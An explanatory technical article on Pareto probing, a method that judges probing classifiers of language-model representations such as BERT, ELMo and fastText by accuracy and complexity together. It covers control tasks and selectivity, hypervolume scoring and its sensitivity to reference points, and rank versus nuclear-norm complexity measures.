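# Pareto probing: judging probing classifiers by accuracy and complexity together

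## What is a probing classifier, and why is its accuracy hard to interpret?

Pareto probing is a method for comparing the internal representations of neural networks, mostly networks that process language. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues introduced it in *Pareto Probing* (2020) to fix an older tool, the probing classifier. A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a larger network's intermediate vectors. These vectors are long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell what they encode about grammar just by looking at them. If the probe predicts the property well on sentences outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the vectors contain it.

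Since about 2019, researchers have disputed what a probe's accuracy shows about a representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, found that researchers took a good score as evidence of a representation's "quality", or of how readable or extractable its information was, often without defining these words. The score also depends on the network, the probe, and the data used to train each, and a figure like 97 percent does not show how much each of these contributed.

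### From a sentence to a label

In the sentence "I will book a room and bring a book," the word "book" is first a verb and then a noun. To run a probing experiment, a researcher feeds the sentence to a language model such as BERT and saves the vector that the model computes for each word (768 numbers in the base version of BERT). If BERT splits a word into pieces, the researcher averages the vectors of the pieces. The researcher then pairs each vector with the word's correct part of speech and trains the probe on thousands of such pairs. The language model stays frozen during this training, because otherwise it could adapt to the task, and the experiment would measure what the model can learn instead of what its vectors already contain.

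A word's representation is the vector that a model or lookup table assigns to it. BERT, its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa, and ELMo, a slightly older model built from recurrent layers, all produce contextual representations, which depend on the sentence around the word. Other representations depend only on the word. For example, fastText learns one vector per word from a large body of text. A one-hot vector has a 1 in a position reserved for its word and zeros elsewhere, and a random vector is a fixed draw of random numbers for each word. Researchers use one-hot and random vectors as baselines because they identify the word but contain no information about its grammar.

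In the example, both occurrences of "book" have the same fastText vector, so a probe that uses fastText must give them the same label and will get at least one wrong. BERT computes a different vector for each, so a probe that uses BERT could get both right.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector $h$ by a matrix $A$ and adds a constant $b$:

$$p(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

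Each row of $A$ belongs to one possible label $t$ and produces a score for it, a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts at least one hidden layer in between:

$$p(t \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

Here $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can capture. The MLP is also much larger than the linear probe. With ELMo's 1,024-number vectors and 45 labels, the linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million.

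Three tasks recur in the Pareto probing experiments. In part-of-speech labeling, the probe predicts each word's part of speech from that word's vector alone. In dependency arc labeling, the probe receives the vectors of two words already known to be linked grammatically and names the relation between them. In the example, the noun "book" depends on "bring", and the correct label is "object". In dependency parsing, a harder task, the probe must recover the whole tree by finding the word that each word attaches to. It must attach the noun "book" to "bring" and not to the earlier verb "book", which also has an object.

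The correct answers come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their grammar marked. Universal Dependencies, an open project, uses one scheme of parts of speech and grammatical relations across languages, so researchers can run roughly the same experiment on Basque as on English. Its *Download UD treebanks* page lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages in the November 2025 release. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues used Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish data from the earlier version 2.5.

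### Control tasks and selectivity

Suppose a probe trained on a network's vectors labels 97 percent of words correctly by part of speech. The network may have placed verbs in one region and nouns in another, so that the probe only had to find the border. Or the vectors may only identify each word, and the probe may have learned from its training data that "room" is a noun and "bring" a verb. In that case, the grammar came from the annotators' labels, and the network supplied little beyond the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*: does a high score show linguistic structure in the representation, "or has the probe just learned the task?"

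Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's non-contextual word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights, which had learned nothing about how words combine. A linear probe on the output still identified English parts of speech with 96.3 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 97.2 percent on ELMo's trained first layer, so if we judge by accuracy alone, training that layer helped by less than one percentage point.

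To address this, they gave the probe a second task, called a control task, that it can solve only by memorizing. For each word type (each distinct word in the vocabulary), they randomly drew one of the Penn Treebank's 45 part-of-speech tags and used it for every occurrence of the word. If "book" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb in every sentence. They drew the tags in the proportions in which they occur in real text. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and learn the arbitrary tag assigned to it, so it can only guess the tags of words missing from the training data.

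Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, with default settings, the linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The MLP was therefore only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points more accurate on the control task, where it had to memorize arbitrary labels.

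The MLP's 92.8 percent on random tags shows that it could memorize nearly the whole vocabulary. It may not have done so on the real task, where an easier method may have been available. But because it could have scored well either way, its 97.3 percent on that task is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy is also hard to interpret, because 71.2 percent on random tags still takes a lot of memorizing.

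Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between representations, as Hewitt and Liang's figures for part-of-speech labeling show:

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

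Probes for parts of speech are more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, where they barely improve on probes of the untrained network. But the second layer has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes on that layer rely on word identity. They don't settle which layer represents parts of speech better.

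On a harder task the case for selective probes gets murkier. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word attaches to, with a control in which every word type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one for pairs of words, scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control. The MLP scored 92.3 and 93.0. It did better on the random task than on the real one, which gives it a selectivity of −0.7, and yet it found over three points more of the real attachments. Hewitt and Liang took this to mean that some of the information about sentence structure in ELMo is out of reach of a bilinear function. Anyone who picked the probe by selectivity alone would miss it. (They could recover some of the MLP's selectivity, at a modest cost in accuracy, by restricting the probe.)

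Researchers still use controls of this kind. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve properties, including parts of speech and dependency relations, through the training of two Pythia language models. They used selectivity to measure whether a property could be read from the vectors at a given point in training, with random labels for each word type as in the 2019 design.

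Others have applied the idea to new confounds. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They copied the model's internal state at each step of that text into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Then they trained linear probes to predict this outcome from the state. States from early in the text lead to a correct answer more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore gives each position a fixed random label, whereas Hewitt and Liang gave one to each word. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836 and the control probes 0.615, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that probes can detect position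 to some extent, but that position doesn't account for the whole result.

### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) disagreed that a probe which learns the task is a problem. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

They start from what probing is supposed to measure. If the aim is to find out how much a representation $R$ reveals about a label $T$, the natural quantity is the mutual information between the two:

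$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For English parts of speech, $H(T)$ is about 3.61 bits. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because that would take the true probabilities of the labels given each vector. A probe $q$ offers an estimate, its cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$, which measures how surprising the correct labels are under the probe's predictions. This estimate always errs on the same side:

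$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \text{the probe's own error} \;\geq\; H(T \mid R)$$

Subtracting the cross-entropy from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty about English parts of speech, so by this estimate BERT's vectors carry at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits. A weaker probe would have given a lower estimate from the same vectors. On this view, a probe can learn to predict the label from the vectors only if they contain the information. Learning the task and finding the structure are therefore the same thing, and Hewitt and Liang's question presents a false choice between them.

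Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to control tasks on similar grounds. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag each word had in training, and the most common tag for words that weren't in the training data. Selecting probes for low control accuracy therefore means selecting probes that are bad at memorizing. But a good deal of linguistic competence is memory, most obviously learning words, so they see no reason to penalize a probe for memorizing.

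Instead of using random labels, one proposal is to compare a contextual vector with a version stripped of context, such as the fastText vector of the same word. The two approaches may be more similar than they seem, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that randomizing the labels and randomizing the representations are equivalent.

So far this is an argument for big probes. The same paper then pushes the reasoning to a conclusion that undercuts probing altogether, and it takes only four steps:

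1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence and nothing else. The same sentence always yields the same vectors.
2. Processing cannot create information. Whatever a function does to the sentence $S$, its output reveals no more about the labels than $S$ did. This is the data-processing inequality, and together with step 1 it means that $I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \leq I(T;S)$.
3. No two words in context ever share a vector. If either the sentence or the position in it differs, so does the vector. This is the weak assumption of the argument, and if it holds, someone with the vectors could in principle work back to the sentence.
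4. Working back to the sentence is itself a kind of processing, so the inequality applies again in the other direction. The recovered sentence can reveal no more about the labels than the vectors did, which means that $I(T;S) \leq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$.

Together, the two inequalities imply that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence itself. This follows from the premises, without any experiment. The same four steps apply to any network, trained or untrained, that keeps its inputs distinct, so a perfect probe would return the same number for all of them. That number measures how far an English sentence determines the parts of speech of its words, so it can't rank one representation above another.

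Steps 1, 2 and 4 are hard to fault, so the argument depends on the assumption in step 3. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues defend it by pointing out that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to have exactly the same vector. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since a network could still be built to give different inputs the same vector. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) later proved that Transformers which read text from left to right give different prompts different final vectors with probability one, both at random initialization and after any finite amount of training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

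The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. And in a left-to-right model, the vector of a word in mid-sentence depends only on the text up to that word. The vector of the first "book" in the example could be used to identify "I will book" but nothing after it, so for that word the equality holds only with the beginning of the sentence.

A better objection accepts all four steps but questions their relevance to real probes. The theorem concerns information that is present in principle, however hard it is to extract. A text in cipher holds as much information as the original for anyone who can break the cipher, but it would be an odd choice for teaching grammar. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues ran into this problem in their own experiments. By their reasoning, BERT can never hold less information than fastText, because one can recover the word from BERT's vector and then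 look up its fastText vector. In Finnish, though, the best probe on BERT left 0.25 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech, while the best probe on fastText left only 0.19. They attributed this impossible result to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set. They called for a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information, but did not offer one.

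*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) identifies the same gap, in that the mutual-information argument is useful in practice only if the probe matches the true distribution of the labels. The paper instead proposes measuring what an agent can learn from a limited amount of data. The data-processing inequality doesn't hold under that measure, so processing a sentence can make information about its grammar more available, which is presumably what people hoped BERT was doing.

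Three of the four people who wrote *Pareto Probing* had also argued for powerful probes, and they still hold that view. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues agree that a researcher who optimizes for accuracy alone learns about the sentence but nothing about the representation. Two representations that both contain all the information in a sentence can still differ in how powerful a probe must be to extract it, and accuracy alone does not measure this difference.

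## How does Pareto probing compare two representations?

Pareto probing compares representations by the best combinations of high accuracy and low complexity that probes can reach on them. Many researchers have instead allowed only linear probes, out of concern that a powerful enough probe could extract grammar from almost any vectors. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues argue that this restriction also fails.

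### Why neither objective works alone

A researcher who cares only about accuracy should remove every limit on the probe. The researcher is then trying to build the best possible part-of-speech tagger, as language-processing researchers did long before anyone probed BERT. That work is useful, but according to the mutual-information argument, it can't rank representations.

Comparing representations by simplicity alone is even less informative, because they all tie. The simplest linear probe has a matrix of all zeros, so it ignores the vector and makes the same prediction for every word.

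Pimentel and colleagues consider a less extreme version, in which the researcher keeps complexity low and picks the representation with the highest accuracy. In all five languages they tested, very simple linear probes were most accurate on one-hot vectors, at least when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values of the probe's matrix). A word's identity is the best single clue to its part of speech, and a very simple probe can't use much else. A one-hot vector contains only that identity, whereas a BERT vector mixes it with everything else the model computes. A researcher who relied only on very simple probes would therefore have to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT vectors do.

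The one-hot baseline's lead may be inflated, because training adjusted its word vectors along with the probe, while all the other vectors stayed frozen. The nuclear norm covers only the probe's matrix, so training could lengthen the word vectors and get the same predictions from a matrix with a smaller norm. The point about word identity holds even without this advantage.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning varied probe complexity by comparing BERT with ELMo at a range of ranks, and found BERT ahead at every one. Pimentel and colleagues took inspiration from that experiment, but point out that it lacked baselines such as one-hot vectors. Without them, no one could tell whether a representation that only identifies each word might beat both models when the probe is simple.

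### The procedure

1. Choose a task, such as part-of-speech labeling, and a complexity measure, such as the nuclear norm.
2. For each representation, train many probes that differ in how powerful they are.
3. Plot each probe as a point, with its complexity on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis.
4. For each representation, drop every probe that another probe on the same representation dominates. The remaining probes form its Pareto frontier.
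5. Compare the frontiers.

The second step takes most of the work. For every combination of language, representation and task, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes. Fifty of them had a limit on the rank of their matrix. The other fifty had a penalty on the nuclear norm, so that training minimized

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \,\lVert W \rVert_*$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm of the probe's matrix. A large $\lambda$ makes complexity expensive and produces a simple probe. They varied $\lambda$ between $2^{-10}$ and 8, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and also ran probes with no penalty.

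For complexity measures based on memorization, they trained 50 MLPs per combination, with settings chosen at random. The MLPs had zero to five hidden layers and 32 to 1,024 hidden units, and dropout, the share of units randomly switched off during training, ranged from zero to one half. An MLP with zero hidden layers is a linear probe. They then trained each design at least once more on scrambled data and used its accuracy there as its complexity. Across the five languages and two labeling tasks, the total was 4,400 linear probes and 2,200 MLP designs.

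### Dominance

Suppose a probe $p$ has complexity $c_p$ and accuracy $a_p$. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give the usual definition of dominance for any number of objectives. For these two, $p$ dominates $q$ if

$$c_p \leq c_q \quad\text{and}\quad a_p \geq a_q$$

and at least one of the inequalities is strict. In words, $p$ is at least as good as $q$ on both counts and better on one. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe dominates it.

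*Pareto Probing* words the definition more weakly, counting a probe as optimal if no competitor has both higher accuracy and lower complexity. The two definitions differ when two probes tie on one measure. Suppose two probes have rank 5, one with an accuracy of 0.90 and the other with 0.88. By the usual definition, the more accurate probe dominates the other. By the weaker one, both are optimal, since neither is simpler. In the terms of *The Hypervolume Indicator*, a survey by Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), the weaker wording excludes a probe only if another "strongly" dominates it, which means beating it on every objective.

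Ties occur in these experiments because rank is a whole number and, for a linear probe, can't exceed the number of labels. Universal Dependencies has 17 parts of speech, so among 50 rank-limited probes, some must have the same rank.

To confuse matters, the introduction to *Pareto Probing* describes optimal probes as "both simpler and more accurate than all others", and at most one probe could fit that description. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Relationship Between Encoded Linguistic Information and Task Performance*, make a similar slip in their formal definition, which requires an optimal model to match or beat every rival on every objective. Both groups clearly mean the usual thing, since they draw frontiers with many points on them. (Xiang and colleagues ask a different question with the same tool. They train translation models to encode more or less grammar, and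 language models to encode more or less phonetic information, and track how well the models do their main job. In Pareto probing only the probe varies.)

Dominance can be defined for whole frontiers as well as single probes. In *Dominance Move* (2017), Li and Yao define one set of points as weakly dominating another if, for every point in the second set, the first has a point that is at least as good on both objectives. When this relation holds between the frontiers of two representations, it is the cleanest result Pareto probing can produce, because the better representation gives at least as much accuracy under any limit on complexity. The result also holds under any change of scale that preserves the order of the probes, such as plotting complexity on a logarithmic axis.

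Often, though, frontiers cross. Here are five made-up probes for two representations, A and B:

| Representation | Complexity | Accuracy | On its own frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.60 | yes |
| A | 5 | 0.90 | yes |
| A | 7 | 0.85 | no |
| B | 1 | 0.70 | yes |
| B | 6 | 0.80 | yes |

A's probe at complexity 7 is not on A's frontier because the one at 5 is both simpler and more accurate. Among the remaining four points, B has the better probe when the complexity limit is at least 1 but below 5, and A does when the limit is 5 or higher, so neither frontier dominates the other.

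We can also pool the probes from both representations and draw one frontier for all of them. Only B's probe at complexity 1 and A's probe at complexity 5 are on it. Pimentel and colleagues call a representation "Pareto dominant" if it has a probe on the pooled frontier. The term is a little unfortunate, because A and B would both be Pareto dominant even though neither dominates the other. In their English part-of-speech experiment with the nuclear norm, the Pareto-dominant representations were one-hot vectors, for simple probes, and ALBERT, for more complex ones.

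### From a frontier to a number

Pimentel and colleagues summarize a frontier in one score, the Pareto hypervolume, which is an area when there are two objectives. Guerreiro and colleagues define the hypervolume using boxes. When this definition is adapted to probing, each probe gets a rectangle that stretches from its complexity to an upper bound $C$, and from zero to its accuracy. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. A dominated probe's rectangle lies entirely inside another one and adds nothing, so the two definitions of optimality give the same score.

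The top edge of this shape is a staircase. At any complexity $c$, its height $a(c)$ is the best accuracy among probes with complexity $c$ or less, or zero if there are none. Dividing the area by the bound gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{PH} = \frac{1}{C}\int_0^C a(c)\,dc$$

PH is the average accuracy of the best probe within a complexity limit chosen at random between 0 and $C$.

With a bound of 10, A's staircase stands at 0.60 from complexity 2 to 5 and at 0.90 from 5 to 10. B's stands at 0.70 from 1 to 6 and at 0.80 from 6 to 10:

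$$\mathrm{PH}_A = \frac{3 \times 0.60 + 5 \times 0.90}{10} = 0.63 \qquad \mathrm{PH}_B = \frac{5 \times 0.70 + 4 \times 0.80}{10} = 0.67$$

So B wins. But why 10? Some bound is necessary, since the last step of each staircase would otherwise go on forever and every representation would have an infinite area. Nothing in the probes themselves says where it should be. With a bound of 20 and exactly the same probes:

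$$\mathrm{PH}_A = \frac{3 \times 0.60 + 15 \times 0.90}{20} = 0.765 \qquad \mathrm{PH}_B = \frac{5 \times 0.70 + 14 \times 0.80}{20} = 0.735$$

At a bound of 14, the order flips and A wins, because A's accuracy is 0.90 and B's is 0.80 throughout the added range above complexity 6.

The bound therefore affects the comparison as well as keeping the score finite. As it grows, each score approaches the accuracy of the representation's best probe, however complex that probe is, and as it shrinks, only the simplest probes count. Choosing a bound means choosing a position between these two degenerate answers, which the method was supposed to avoid. *Hypervolume-based Multiobjective Optimization* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2012), which Pimentel and colleagues cite for the measure, describes search methods built on such indicators as a way to incorporate the user's preferences implicitly. In probing,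 the preference is about how much complex probes should matter.

How much this matters depends on the complexity measure. Label-shuffled accuracy, the accuracy with which a probe memorizes random labels, can't exceed 1. Rank, the number of independent directions in a matrix, can't exceed the matrix's smaller dimension. The nuclear norm has no upper limit. Pimentel and colleagues capped it at 400 for part-of-speech and dependency arc labeling, and at 700 for their dependency parsing curves. They divided the areas for rank and nuclear norm by the maximum complexity, as in the formula above. They don't explain the choice of 400 or 700, and changing the cap from one to the other could in principle change which representation scores higher.

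### Other choices that move the score

Researchers in optimization measure the area from the worst corner of the plot, which they call the reference point. The horizontal bound is one of its coordinates, and the lowest accuracy that counts is the other. Hardly any probe scores near zero, since one that always guesses "noun" gets a fair share of words right, so zero is not a neutral choice for the lowest accuracy. Suppose such guessing reaches 0.50 in the example, and we count only accuracy above that level. With a bound of 10, A now scores 0.23 and B 0.22, so A wins at the same bound where it lost before.

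The reversal comes from the left edge of the plot, where B has a probe at complexity 1 and A has none until complexity 2. That interval adds 0.70 to B's area and nothing to A's. A's area there should not be zero, because a probe on any representation can ignore the vector and guess. Adding that probe to both representations, at complexity 0 and accuracy 0.50, has the same effect on the ranking as raising the floor.

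The shape of the frontier between the points matters as well. A staircase assumes nothing about probes that nobody trained. Joining the points with straight lines assumes that intermediate probes exist with intermediate accuracies, and it gives a larger area. Pimentel and colleagues don't specify in the article which they used. With dozens of probes close together the difference is probably small. With few points it can decide the outcome, as the example shows at a bound of 13:

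| How the area is measured | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, bound 10 | 0.630 | 0.670 | B |
| Steps, bound 20 | 0.765 | 0.735 | A |
| Steps, bound 10, only accuracy above 0.50 | 0.230 | 0.220 | A |
| Straight lines, bound 10 | 0.675 | 0.695 | B |
| Steps, bound 13 | 0.692 | 0.700 | B |
| Straight lines, bound 13 | 0.727 | 0.719 | A |

So the same four frontier points support either ranking. The example is deliberately close, but it isn't the only one. In an example from Li and Yao, one set of points beats another by 44 to 40 when the reference point is (11, 9), but loses by 48 to 49 when it moves to (10, 11).

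*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common rule for placing the reference point. Researchers pool the results of all competitors, keep the non-dominated points, and place the reference point slightly beyond the worst remaining value on each axis. The paper uses a margin of a tenth of the range, which would put the reference point for A and B at complexity 5.4 and accuracy 0.68. Only the two points on the pooled frontier are better than this on both axes, and each covers an area of exactly 0.088, so A and B tie. The rule means researchers don't have to choose the reference point themselves, but it also makes a representation's score depend on which others are in the comparison.

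Rescaling the scores afterward creates the same dependence. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) compares versions of a type of neural network by the hypervolume of their test error against two measures of size, and divides every result by that of the best version. This does not change the ranking within one experiment, but a score of 0.9 means 90 percent of the best version's hypervolume, so the score would change if a better version were added.

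If one frontier dominates another, its area can't be smaller, wherever the corner is placed, because its rectangles cover everything that the other's cover. Guerreiro and colleagues say the main theoretical reason for the measure's popularity is a stricter version of this property, in which the better set always gets the larger score. But a larger area doesn't establish dominance, as A and B show.

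This is a good reason to publish the curve alongside the score, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend. Their own reason is that a score alone would again reduce the analysis to a single number, which is also their objection to accuracy. The curves for A and B show that B is better for probes with complexity below 5 and A is better for the rest, whereas the scores of 0.63 and 0.67 show only that B is better under one set of conventions. The curves also show whether accuracy climbs steadily with complexity or reaches its ceiling almost at once, which can differ completely between two frontiers with the same area.

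### Picking the best of many runs

So far the example has treated every point as exact. But a real probe's results vary with its random starting weights and with the sentences in the test set. The frontier keeps only the probes with the best results, so some of them are there because of luck rather than quality.

Suppose a researcher tests ten equally complex probes, each with a true accuracy of 0.80, on 400 words. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest score would overstate its probe's true accuracy by about 0.03 on average. With 25,000 test words, the excess would fall to about 0.004. In practice, all the probes are tested on the same words, so their errors partly coincide and the excess is smaller. Several of the published differences between BERT and fastText on part-of-speech labeling are 0.02 or less, so the excess is not negligible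 for a language with a small treebank.

If both representations benefit equally from luck, the comparison may still be fair. The problem is worse when one of them gets more attempts. Another probe can extend the frontier or leave it unchanged, but it can never lower it, so on the data used for selection the hypervolume only rises with the number of runs. Feurer and colleagues measured this effect outside probing. They tuned two kinds of classifier on a data set of 1,000 credit records, with precision and recall as the two objectives, and computed the hypervolume on the validation data after different numbers of random trials:

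| Classifier | 50 trials | 100 trials | 200 trials | 500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.566 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Linear model | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.633 | 0.634 |

Someone who gave one classifier 50 trials and the other 500 could make either of them win.

Pimentel and colleagues avoided the crudest form of this problem by training the same number of probes for every representation, but equal numbers don't guarantee equally good searches. The same range of $\lambda$ can produce quite different norms for different representations, because a probe on longer vectors needs smaller weights to reach the same predictions. One representation may end up with many probes in the region where accuracy climbs, and another with few. The quality of the search can matter as much as its length. *Automatic Discovery of Privacy-Utility Pareto Fronts* (2019) compares a guided search with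 random sampling on the same problems, and in nearly every experiment the guided search found a frontier with a larger hypervolume. Sampling that takes little computation also sometimes misses most of the frontier. Xiang and colleagues first tried saving copies of a model at different points in its ordinary training. The copies all encoded similar amounts of linguistic information and performed worse than the finished model, so the researchers had to train models specifically for the trade-off.

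Choosing the frontier on the test data adds another bias. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher selects a model on validation data and then measures it once on test data, so the selection doesn't inflate the final score. This is harder with a frontier, because two probes may both be optimal on the validation data, and then one may dominate the other on the test data. Feurer and colleagues argue that dropping the dominated probe and computing the area from the rest overestimates the hypervolume, since a user who had only the validation results could well have picked that probe. The overestimate is even larger when someone submits hundreds of models and uses the test data to choose among them.

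They instead fix the frontier on the validation data, measure those models on the test data, and compute the area twice. The optimistic area uses the models that still look best on the test data, and the pessimistic area uses the ones that look worst. They count one classifier as better only if its pessimistic area exceeds the other's optimistic area. By this standard, the linear model wins after 50 trials and the random forest wins after 200, but the comparison is inconclusive after 100 and 500. Between 200 and 500 trials, the random forest's pessimistic area fell from 0.606 to 0.572 even as its validation score rose, so the extra trials had mostly found models that did well on the validation data by chance.

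A credit data set of that size is an extreme case, and Feurer and colleagues chose it partly because its results vary so much. Probing also has the advantage that a trained probe's rank or nuclear norm doesn't depend on the test sentences, so only its accuracy can shift. Label-shuffled accuracy is a less stable measure of complexity because it depends on a separate training run and a random permutation of the labels, so noise can move a point sideways as well as up or down.

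Pimentel and colleagues don't state which data they used to select the frontier, and their tables list one hypervolume per representation, with no range. Watanabe (2023) observes that researchers often publish Pareto frontiers without showing how much they vary between random seeds, and offers software for plotting this variation as an empirical attainment surface. The researcher repeats the whole search several times and draws, for example, the line that at least half of the searches reached. For probing, that would mean training several sets of 50 probes per representation instead of one, which is practical because the probes are small. If the frontiers for two representations vary enough between searches to overlap, a difference of a hundredth between their hypervolumes is not worth interpreting.

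## How can the complexity of a probe be measured?

The choice of complexity measure can change which representation scores higher. Pimentel and colleagues computed hypervolumes for Finnish part-of-speech labeling with several measures. With linear probes, fastText scores higher than BERT when complexity is measured by nuclear norm (0.90 to 0.86) but lower when it is measured by rank (0.78 to 0.80). With MLP probes and label-shuffled accuracy as the measure, the two tie at 0.71. Noise may explain some of these gaps, but the measures also define complexity differently.

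### Rank and nuclear norm

The complexity of a linear probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$, can be measured from its matrix $W$, which has a row for each of the $|T|$ labels and a column for each of the $d$ numbers in $h$. Constant terms can be included as an extra column in $W$ if every vector gets an extra entry of 1. Without this extra column, $W$ has 17 rows and 768 columns for the base version of BERT and the 17 parts of speech in Universal Dependencies.

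Singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part takes the component of $h$ along one direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and distributes the result over the labels in the proportions given by $u_i$. The rank of $W$ is the number of parts with a non-zero singular value. A rank-1 probe reduces the 768 numbers in $h$ to a single number. It can assign different labels to different ranges of that number if it has a constant for each label, but it cannot use a second property of the word.

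To cap the rank at $r$, Pimentel and colleagues split the matrix in two:

$$W = W_l^\top W_r$$

$W_r$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, so it compresses the vector into $r$ numbers. $W_l^\top$ then turns these into label scores. The scores depend on the vector only through these $r$ numbers, so the rank of $W$ can't exceed $r$, whatever happens in training. With $r = 3$, the BERT probe has 2,355 weights instead of 13,056.

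Hewitt and Manning had used a similar cap in their 2019 comparison of BERT and ELMo. Their structural probe projects word vectors into a smaller space, where the squared distance between two words should match the number of links between them in the parse tree. The dimension of that space caps the projection's rank, and a low rank was enough to recover parse trees from both ELMo and BERT. Because the structural probe produces distances instead of label scores, its rank can be as high as $d$.

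The nuclear norm adds up the singular values instead of counting them:

$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$$

These measures can rank two probes differently. A matrix with singular values 10, 0.1 and 0.1 has rank 3 and a nuclear norm of 10.2. One with singular values 6 and 6 has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 12, so it is simpler by rank and more complex by nuclear norm.

Training can reduce the nuclear norm gradually, whereas rank changes only in whole steps. The norm is also convex, so penalizing it doesn't create false minima where training a linear probe could get stuck. For matrices whose singular values are at most 1, it is the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank. Training minimizes the probe's cross-entropy on the labeled words, $-\sum_i \log p(t^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)})$, plus the norm weighted by $\lambda$.

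In many machine learning problems, a penalty like this raises accuracy on new data because it stops the model from fitting noise. Pimentel and colleagues expected any restriction to lower the accuracy of their linear probes, which underfit because they have few inputs and many training examples.

### What the two measures respond to

A linear probe's rank can't exceed the number of labels, because $W$ has one row per label. With softmax, the highest useful rank is one lower. Adding the same amount to every label's score doesn't change the probabilities, so we can subtract the average row of $W$ from each row without affecting any prediction. The rows then sum to zero, so at most $|T| - 1$ are independent. A linear probe for the 17 parts of speech therefore never needs a rank above 16, whatever representation it uses. The length of the rank axis depends on the annotation scheme. A rank-5 probe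 is 29 percent of the way along the axis with 17 labels, but only 10 percent with 50.

Rank also ignores any invertible linear transformation of the representation. Suppose we replace every vector $h$ with $Mh$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix. The probe $WM^{-1}$ then gives exactly the same scores as before:

$$(WM^{-1})(Mh) = Wh$$

Multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the rank, so every probe on the old vectors has an equally accurate counterpart of the same rank on the new ones. If training always found the best probe, the two frontiers would be identical. This is desirable because the units of a vector shouldn't matter. But $M$ could also shrink the one direction that separates nouns from verbs to a millionth of its former size. A probe trained in practice might well miss that direction, even though using it would still require a rank of only 1.

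The nuclear norm, by contrast, depends on the scale of the vectors. If we double every vector, the matrix $W/2$ gives the same predictions as $W$ did on the original vectors. Its singular values are half as large, and so is their sum, the nuclear norm, so the probe counts as half as complex even though its predictions are the same. Training changes too, because a penalty of $\lambda$ on the doubled vectors has the same effect as $\lambda/2$ on the originals.

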